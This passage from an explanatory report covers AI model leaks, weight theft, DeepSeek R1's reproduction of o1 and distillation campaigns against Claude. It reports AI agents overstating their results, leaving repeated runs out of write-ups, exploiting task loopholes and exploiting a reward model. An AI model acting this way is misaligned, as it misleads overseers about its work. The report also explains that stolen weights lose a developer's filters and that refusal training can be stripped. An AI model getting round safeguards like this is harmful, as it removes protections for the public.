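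The leak may have pushed Meta towards this, but Meta had been sharing models with researchers since before LLaMA. It had also just seen thousands of outsiders improve its work for free, which was at least as good a reason as the leak to let them continue.

### Miqu

In late January 2024, an anonymous user leaked the weights of Miqu, a descendant of Llama 2, and the news spread through 4chan. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early testers found that on most tests Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the best model that the French company Mistral had released openly. On one benchmark, it beat every model except GPT-4.

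Users spent several days guessing where the model came from. Then Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He called it an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. He said pre-training had finished in September 2023, which was about four months before the leak.

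The customer's copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to lower precision. Users converted it back to the usual format to train it further, but this didn't restore the lost precision, so the leaked copy wasn't quite equal to the original.

### The Claude Code source code

On 31 March 2026 the AI company Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code for the software around a leading model in Claude Code, its programming tool, but not the model itself. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) explains that some of the tool's ability comes from this software, called a "harness", which directs the model's use of other programs and gives it instructions and guardrails. A debugging file in a routine update led to the code, about 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked*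 (2026) reports that a developer named Chaofan Shou had posted the discovery on X by 4:23 am New York time. Anthropic confirmed the exposure and blamed "human error, not a security breach", according to Axios's *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). An early version of the tool had also exposed its code in February 2025.

The first rewrite appeared within hours. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer and very heavy user of Claude Code, writes in *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026) that he woke at 4 am to the news, ported the core features to the programming language Python, and published the result before sunrise. He used Codex, OpenAI's competing coding agent. The project collected about 100,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) within days, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code.

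Jin hadn't produced an equivalent of the original in those few hours, so they don't count as a copying time. In his own notes, he described the Python version as "not yet a complete one-to-one replacement". The commands he lists print summaries of the port, list its parts or compare it with the original, and none of them gets a model to write code. A later version in Rust does work as an agent, but the copied harness doesn't include a model. Users still have to supply an account key from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider, according to UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, so anyone who runs the copy with Claude still pays Anthropic.

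Anthropic had more trouble suppressing its code than Meta had with LLaMA on GitHub. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic filed over 8,100 takedown requests, but soon narrowed them to just under a hundred copies. A rewrite is harder to remove than a duplicate because copyright protects a program's text much more than the ideas behind it. For this reason, software companies have long used "clean-room" rewrites, in which one team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen it writes new code. Jin also calls his version clean-room, although he had read the exposed code. It is unclear whether that is legally sufficient, or how far copyright protects a program that an AI reportedly wrote about 90% of. Attempting such a rewrite takes much less work with a coding agent.

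Axios thought the roadmap was the most valuable part of the leak for competitors. The code included dozens of features that looked finished but that Anthropic hadn't released, such as an assistant that keeps working while its user is idle. Rivals in Mansfield's data took 12 to 18 months to hear of a decision to develop a new product, whereas Anthropic's rivals could all read about these features on the same morning. The rest of the code probably saved them less time. Outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, and by July 2026 *Harness Engineering* counted more than two dozen actively maintained harnesses beyond the eleven systems it studied.

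### Six hours and ten chips

Even a very large model can be copied quickly. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA, would take up 2.8 terabytes if each parameter were stored in 8 bits (one byte). A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer that file in about 6.2 hours. By comparison, the Soviet Union needed nearly three years, and about 40,000 drawings of 105,000 parts, to get its copy of the B-29 into the air.

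Running the model takes more equipment than moving it. The model can answer at a useful speed only if its weights are in the fast memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the model would fill 35 H100s. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so ten would be enough. These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing, and serving thousands of people at once takes many copies of the model. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would roughly halve both the transfer time and the number of chips. Even without rounding, a medium-sized company could get enough hardware to hold the model, and this is a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train one.

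### Which safeguards travel with the file

The developer of a closed model can use separate programs on its own computers to check each request and answer, have staff look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, and fix a fault for everyone at once. The weights file contains none of these safeguards, so someone who runs it on their own chips bypasses them. Stanford put a content filter in front of its public Alpaca demo, but a hobbyist with a home-made Alpaca had no such filter. Stanford took the demo down after about a week because of the hosting costs and because the filter wasn't good enough.

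Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the weights themselves, so a copy keeps it, but a new owner can undo it. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government report, warns that people with direct access to weights can strip out safety features. Users of closed models sometimes get round refusals too, but the developer has a chance to notice and respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a thief would also have none of a company's legal, commercial or reputational reasons for caution. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the risk that a thief could pass an unrestricted version on to others.

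### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No such case had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the year since. LLaMA and Miqu were not frontier models when they leaked. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after LLaMA appeared on 4chan. A customer's employee leaked Miqu, and someone Meta had approved apparently leaked LLaMA, so neither leak is an example of a rival breaking into a developer's systems.

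The closest case in 2026 was at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins that October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports the company's statement that the intruders had accessed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A Chinese summary of the company's notice, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), describes the models as unfinished weights. Criminals therefore probably accessed some companies' weights in 2026, but there is no sign that these included a frontier model's.

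The intruders may have wanted working logins more than weights. Fireworks linked the break-ins to a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it, sometimes running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. A login is worth more to that business than a half-trained model. Public accusations against state rivals have also concerned something other than weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying leading American models through distillation, which needs only a model's answers.

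Developers' security gives little reason to be confident that the weights are safe. Some developers have committed to protecting them against crime syndicates and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others have made no public commitment. A competent theft could also go unnoticed, since copying a file leaves the original in place, and a developer that noticed a theft would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. The public knows about LLaMA and Miqu because the people who leaked them wanted others to download the files.

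## From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek R1: rebuilding a method from its results

OpenAI's o1 never leaked, so rivals could query the product and read its announced scores but had no access to its weights, code or training recipe. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, still released R1, a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, on 20 January 2025. That was 130 days (about 4.3 months) after OpenAI first showed o1's results on 12 September 2024.

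### What OpenAI showed and what it withheld

o1 was the first prominent model to write a long reasoning trace before each answer. In September customers got an early version, o1-preview, but OpenAI also published scores for the stronger o1, which it released in December. The clearest gain was on AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 9% of the 2024 problems on a single attempt, while o1-preview solved 45% and o1 solved 74%.

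OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported in a few sentences that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to reason, and that its accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. OpenAI didn't disclose the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the model's attempts.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning traces and gave users a summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, a wish to monitor unaltered traces for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison interpreted "competitive advantage" as stopping other developers from training on the traces. OpenAI did publish traces for several difficult problems as a showcase, so rivals had a few samples of successful reasoning.

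### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, its own pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a simple program scored them. In mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it ran the code against tests. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but did not score the reasoning itself.

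The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and limits how far the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems.

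R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its answers grew longer. Late in training, it began using the word "wait" much more often as it rechecked its work. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained V3-Base on thousands of R1-Zero's reasoning traces, which people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten to be readable | 59.0% |
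| 2 | Used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| 3 | Collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the stage 2 model, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained V3-Base on all of them | 78.1% |
| 4 | Used reinforcement learning again, on both reasoning problems and general requests | 79.8% |

Most of these stages made the model more pleasant to use, and the final AIME score is only about two points above R1-Zero's.

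The reinforcement learning took 512 chips about 198 hours for R1-Zero and another 80 hours for R1, less than 12 days in total. DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, including the chip time for creating training examples. That figure excludes V3-Base, whose final training had cost several million dollars, and the experiments that didn't work. For example, DeepSeek tried training a second model to score each step of the reasoning, but found it difficult even to define a step, and the model being trained learned to exploit the second model's mistakes.

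It is disputed whether outputs copied from OpenAI's models also contributed to R1, but the reinforcement learning method doesn't seem to depend on them. DeepSeek also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The resulting model solved 22% of the AIME problems, compared with 8% for Alibaba's instruction-following version.

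### How close R1 came

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. The September columns come from OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | o1-preview, September | o1, September | o1, December | R1, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |

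R1 scored slightly below even o1-preview on the science questions, so on that test DeepSeek hadn't yet matched what OpenAI had released in September. It was much further behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 30% to o1's 47%. The 4.3-month lag applies to mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers.

DeepSeek tested R1 itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. Two other tests provide useful checks on DeepSeek's results. On AIME 2025, a competition held after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 80%. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model four days after its release, in the ranking that adjusts for writing style.

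On 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, which solved 97% of the AIME 2024 problems.

### Other laboratories and small reproductions

DeepSeek had shown an unfinished reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview's release. DeepSeek reported that the model scored higher than o1-preview on AIME but much lower on GPQA Diamond, and did not publish its weights or method at the time. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview with open weights about a week later. In DeepSeek's tests, QwQ-32B-Preview beat o1-preview on AIME, with 50%, but scored only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond.

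Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December and let users read its reasoning, but didn't explain how it had trained the model. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, with an AIME score of 77.5% and its own paper on reinforcement learning. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot did not use a judge for each step of the reasoning. Two companies would be unlikely to announce such similar methods on the same day if the solution had been very hard to find.

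DeepSeek published R1's weights and method on the day it released the model, which made the next round of copying much faster. Within four days Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues announced TinyZero. They had trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them, and the computing cost less than $30. TinyZero reproduced the effect DeepSeek had seen in R1-Zero, but only in one game.

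A Stanford-led team reproduced a different part of o1's behaviour. Its model, s1, did better when made to reason for longer, and it beat o1-preview on AIME after just 26 minutes of training on 16 chips. But the team trained s1 on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's model, so it didn't reproduce how a model learns to reason without another model's examples.

Reproducing that process at a larger scale was harder. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University used GRPO on the same 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had used in one of its experiments. DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME, but the team's first attempt reached only 30%, and the team suspected that the R1 paper had left out important details. By March 2025, the team had fixed several problems and reached 50%. A well-equipped team had thus recovered the missing know-how by trial and error about eight weeks after R1's release,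 whereas comparable trials with jet engines would take years.

### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

People were predicting quick copying before reasoning models existed. OpenAI released its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, and in October it held a workshop on the model with Stanford University. Participants suggested that a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results.

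| Model of similar or greater size | Event | Time since the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Gopher | Finishes training in secret, December 2020 | About 7 months |
| PanGu-α, from a Huawei-led team | Paper, April 2021 | 11 months |
| Naver's HyperCLOVA | Announcement, May 2021 | 12 months |
| AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 | Release, August 2021 | Over 14 months |
| Meta's OPT-175B | Release of weights to researchers, May 2022 | 23 months |

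The forecast was right for Gopher, but nobody outside DeepMind could know this until the company revealed the model in December 2021, after more than 18 months. The forecast was a few months too short if judged by public announcements. PanGu-α took about six months and HyperCLOVA about seven, counting from the workshop instead of the paper. But PanGu-α was trained on far less text for its size than GPT-3, so it was a weaker match for GPT-3 than you would expect from its number of parameters.

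OpenAI had described GPT-3's design and training data in some detail, so its rivals mostly needed compute, engineers and a reason to spend the money. The engineering could still be difficult. Hardware failures forced Meta's team to restart OPT-175B's training by hand at least 35 times in two months.

AlphaFold 2 is a better parallel to o1 because DeepMind at first gave only an outline of its method, after winning a protein-prediction contest in November 2020. Minkyung Baek, David Baker and their colleagues at the University of Washington combined that outline with their own ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which they described in a preprint in June 2021. It was clearly better than earlier public programs and close to AlphaFold 2, but less accurate. No system matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy until after DeepMind published its full method and code that July. In 2022, another academic group built OpenFold,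 a trainable reproduction that was equally accurate.

### What a rival gains from knowing that something works

A laboratory that knows an idea works has a reason to keep going after early failures. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer and didn't improve meaningfully on AIME. The method worked on larger models. A company that had never heard of o1 might reasonably have concluded from the small models that the idea was bad, much as Soviet physicists gave up on natural-uranium reactors until spies reported that the Allies were building them.

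OpenAI's announcement also narrowed the search by directing rivals to reinforcement learning and long reasoning traces, and its graphs suggested that more compute would keep helping. Rivals could then measure their progress on public tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, that the key is "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier and sufficient computational resources". None of these was secret by 2024, though not everyone had access to them.

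The announcement explains only part of DeepSeek's speed. The company had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and was already using it to improve mathematical reasoning. The press had also been reporting on a secret OpenAI reasoning project since November 2023, first under the name Q* and later as Strawberry. Counting from the first of those reports, the lag was about 14 months. DeepSeek might have built something like R1 in 2025 even if OpenAI had kept o1 secret, though probably later and with less confidence.

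Methods also spread in other ways, most visibly through papers and open code, but also when researchers talk at conferences or change jobs. Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Two of the researchers behind Meta's LLaMA helped found Mistral in 2023.

Staff moves probably explain little about how DeepSeek built R1. In 2025 Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Staff moves may explain more about who benefited from R1 afterwards. Luo Fuli, who co-wrote the R1 paper, left DeepSeek and later led the development of language models at the phone maker Xiaomi.

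### Can AI rediscover a method on its own?

If AI systems could find a hidden method by themselves, a rival would need chips but few experts. In 2026, Epoch AI tested this by asking AI agents to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no prior exposure to the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

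Neither came close. Epoch AI credited Sol with 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. (If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, 15% of the gain would bring it to 51.5.) A generous reading gives Sol 35%, but the lower figure accounts for how much its method slowed training. Owen and Bye also think Sol got its small improvement by copying older methods.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their records show they recognised this, but Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. Anyone hoping to copy a rival this way would need the experts this approach was supposed to replace to check the work.

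Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on text about SDPO. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when the researchers gave it the paper. Prior exposure to SDPO helped Astra, but implementing a known method was still difficult, as it had been for the people who tried to reproduce R1.

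Astra's behaviour also suggests a new way for methods to spread. Once a model has learned a published technique, its users can benefit from the technique without having heard of it. Publishing a method may therefore spread it further than it used to, while a method that stays out of the training data remains about as hidden as before.

Epoch AI's test covered a single method, and nobody had told the agents which general approach worked, an advantage DeepSeek had. A separate July 2026 study, discussed in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to work on them. The papers' authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but fell short on the open-ended research.

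Agents do much better when the goal is narrow and easy to measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable 5 beat the best known solution, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol went further, carrying out post-training on another OpenAI model with fairly vague instructions. But Sol had OpenAI's tools and code, which an outsider trying to copy the company would lack.

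The deeper ideas have mostly come from people so far. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Muon, a human-invented training algorithm from October 2024, cut the time by 21%. Four recent improvements are labeled as AI-assisted. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reported that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

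## Training on a rival's answers: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek had to work out for itself how OpenAI had trained o1. A company can skip some of that work by distilling a rival's model, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and this is an accepted practice. But since early 2025, American AI companies and the US government have accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

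### How one model learns from another

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model must continue "She poured milk into her" with "coffee" (score 4), "tea" (2) or "shoe" (0). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 67%, 24% and 9%, which makes the less likely words easier to learn from.

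In Hinton's method, a strong "teacher" model and a weaker "student" read the same text. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = − Σ_i p_i log q_i

The p values are the teacher's probabilities and the q values are the student's. The loss is lowest when the two match, so the student learns that "tea" was a reasonable alternative and "shoe" was not. It could not learn this from a single sentence ending in "coffee".

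Customers of a closed model can't use this method because they get only text, one token at each step, and not the full probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The student instead trains on a simpler loss, −log q for the token the teacher chose. In theory this works too. If the teacher outputs "coffee" 87% of the time and "tea" 12% of the time, the average of the simpler loss over many samples approaches Hinton's loss at a temperature of 1. But the copier needs far more examples to average out the randomness in the teacher's choices. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects article and builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this second method.

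Reasoning traces are especially valuable for training because an answer alone shows little about how to solve a hard problem. OpenAI hid o1's traces partly for this reason, and Lambert thinks Google also began hiding Gemini's because it feared distillation.

A strong model can also help a rival without supplying answers to imitate. It can write practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the rival model's attempts during reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts all of these uses as distillation, as do most of the accusations.

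### What the student picks up

In 2023 there was good reason to think distillation was overrated. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a paper by Berkeley researchers, found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT had mostly learned its style. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and were trained on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. More of this data barely helped on tasks it didn't cover, while starting from a better base model helped a lot.

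By 2025 the base models were much better, and some teachers wrote out their reasoning. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples collected while making R1. Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
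| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its size. The smallest student gets 86% of R1's score on MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems, but only 36% of R1's score on AIME. Testing it only on MATH would make it seem a much better copy than it is.

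DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers. That version scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. For a model of this size, training on R1's answers therefore worked far better than DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek owned R1 and had all of its reasoning, which a rival using an API normally doesn't get.

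Epoch AI found that the distilled models it studied needed several times less pre-training compute than other models with similar scores on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. It distrusts these numbers because they differ so much between the two tests and because developers can tune a distilled model to particular benchmarks, so it also looked at broader evidence. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

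Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation can reduce the compute needed "several-fold" across a broad range of skills. For example, if a company has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes it three times as efficient, it can compete as if it had three-tenths. This would help a lot, but not enough for the company to catch up. Epoch AI did not convert the saving into months, which would be hard to do.

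### Millions of exchanges

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in early 2025, when it alleged that DeepSeek had taken reasoning traces from its models to train R1. Anthropic published much more detailed charges on 23 February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

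Anthropic said it had identified the labs behind the campaigns from network addresses and other data attached to the requests. It said it traced this data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic's post didn't include the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours to collect its answers, though training on those answers would have taken much longer.

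In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Lawfare reported that Anthropic warned in the letter that such campaigns would help Chinese companies sooner match the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) later raised the figure for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges and added several companies.

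| Accusation | Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | – |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | – |
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | – |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
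| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's two figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together. The totals also include very different activities. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models, while Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic also accused SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, of training on Claude conversations it had bought from outside vendors.

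Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of sometimes passing their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days, and says DeepSeek forwarded data that included working logins for a Russian government database. If this is true, some people who thought they were seeing how good Moonshot's model, Kimi, had become were actually using Claude. A company that does this can match a rival's product immediately without copying anything, but only until the rival cuts it off.

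In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. They also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's.

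On 30 September OpenAI also reported a campaign, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It described an effort, begun in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and said the operators had not broken its encryption or reached stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, didn't offer hard evidence for this.

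### The replies

DeepSeek's researchers answered the original charge about R1 in 2025, while *Nature* was reviewing their paper. They told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-generated text, as nearly every recent model has.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the June letter or, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), on the September report. Chinese state media defended the company. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic also accused eleven weeks later. Tian blamed the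 accusations on "technological hegemony anxiety" and said that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". He also pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American government's charges as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Tian is right that distillation is ordinary, as Anthropic agrees, but this doesn't answer the complaint about thousands of fraudulent accounts. Companies had long forbidden customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, although Lambert writes that they took no action against smaller developers who did so. Anthropic also has a political interest. It supports American limits on chip exports to China, and it argued in February that distillation explains why Chinese companies seem to be keeping up despite those limits.

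### Checking the claims against release dates

The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a serious problem with dates. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before at least eight of the twelve were public. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Google's two Gemini 2.5 previews appeared in the spring and xAI's Grok 4 in July. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 followed in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

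The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released successors to V3 until the end of the year, so some of these could have learned from the newer American models. But Sonnet 4.5 came out too late for a period that ended in mid-2025. The list also doesn't explain how DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics scores in January 2025, because it omits o1, and GPT-4o, the best listed model clearly available in time, was far worse at mathematics. DeepSeek may still have used o1's reasoning, but the list provides no evidence that it did.

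The list for Moonshot also contains an oddity. It includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which Moonshot could simply download.

A more important claim is that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and customers apparently couldn't use Fable 5 for about half of that time. According to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis of American AI licensing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and the models returned on 1 July.

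| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | 0 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models | 3 |
| 1 July | The models return | 22 |
| First week of July | Earliest activity in the campaign that OpenAI partly attributes to Moonshot | 22 to 28 |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 | 37 |

This left Moonshot at most 18 days to query Fable 5, 15 of them just before the announcement. In the first three days, before the withdrawal, it could have collected about 750,000 exchanges at the average rate Anthropic reported for Moonshot that summer. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, puts a typical dataset for this kind of training at around a million prompts. So Moonshot could have gathered a useful amount if it had been ready on launch day, and MiniMax had already shown that a company can switch models within 24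 hours.

Using the data in time would have been harder. A model of K3's size takes months to pre-train, so most of its pre-training was probably over before Fable 5 launched. Training on a teacher's answers is also only an early step in post-training. Developers then generate and filter more examples and do a lot of reinforcement learning. Lambert therefore thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models. He also thinks Chinese companies couldn't afford to use such an expensive model to grade attempts during reinforcement learning.

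Anthropic's report gives the agencies' claim little support. It describes Moonshot as using mostly Claude Opus, an older line of models. It mentions Fable only in the case of Zhipu, which tried to learn the model's hacking skills and gave up because of its safeguards. If Anthropic had seen Moonshot taking large amounts of data from its newest public model, it had every reason to say so. But the American government may have other evidence, and White House officials had already made the same claim, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Some Fable 5 data may have gone into K3, but it probably made little difference.

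The campaign OpenAI described started even later, at most 15 days before the K3 announcement. If Moonshot was behind it, the data was probably for a model after K3.

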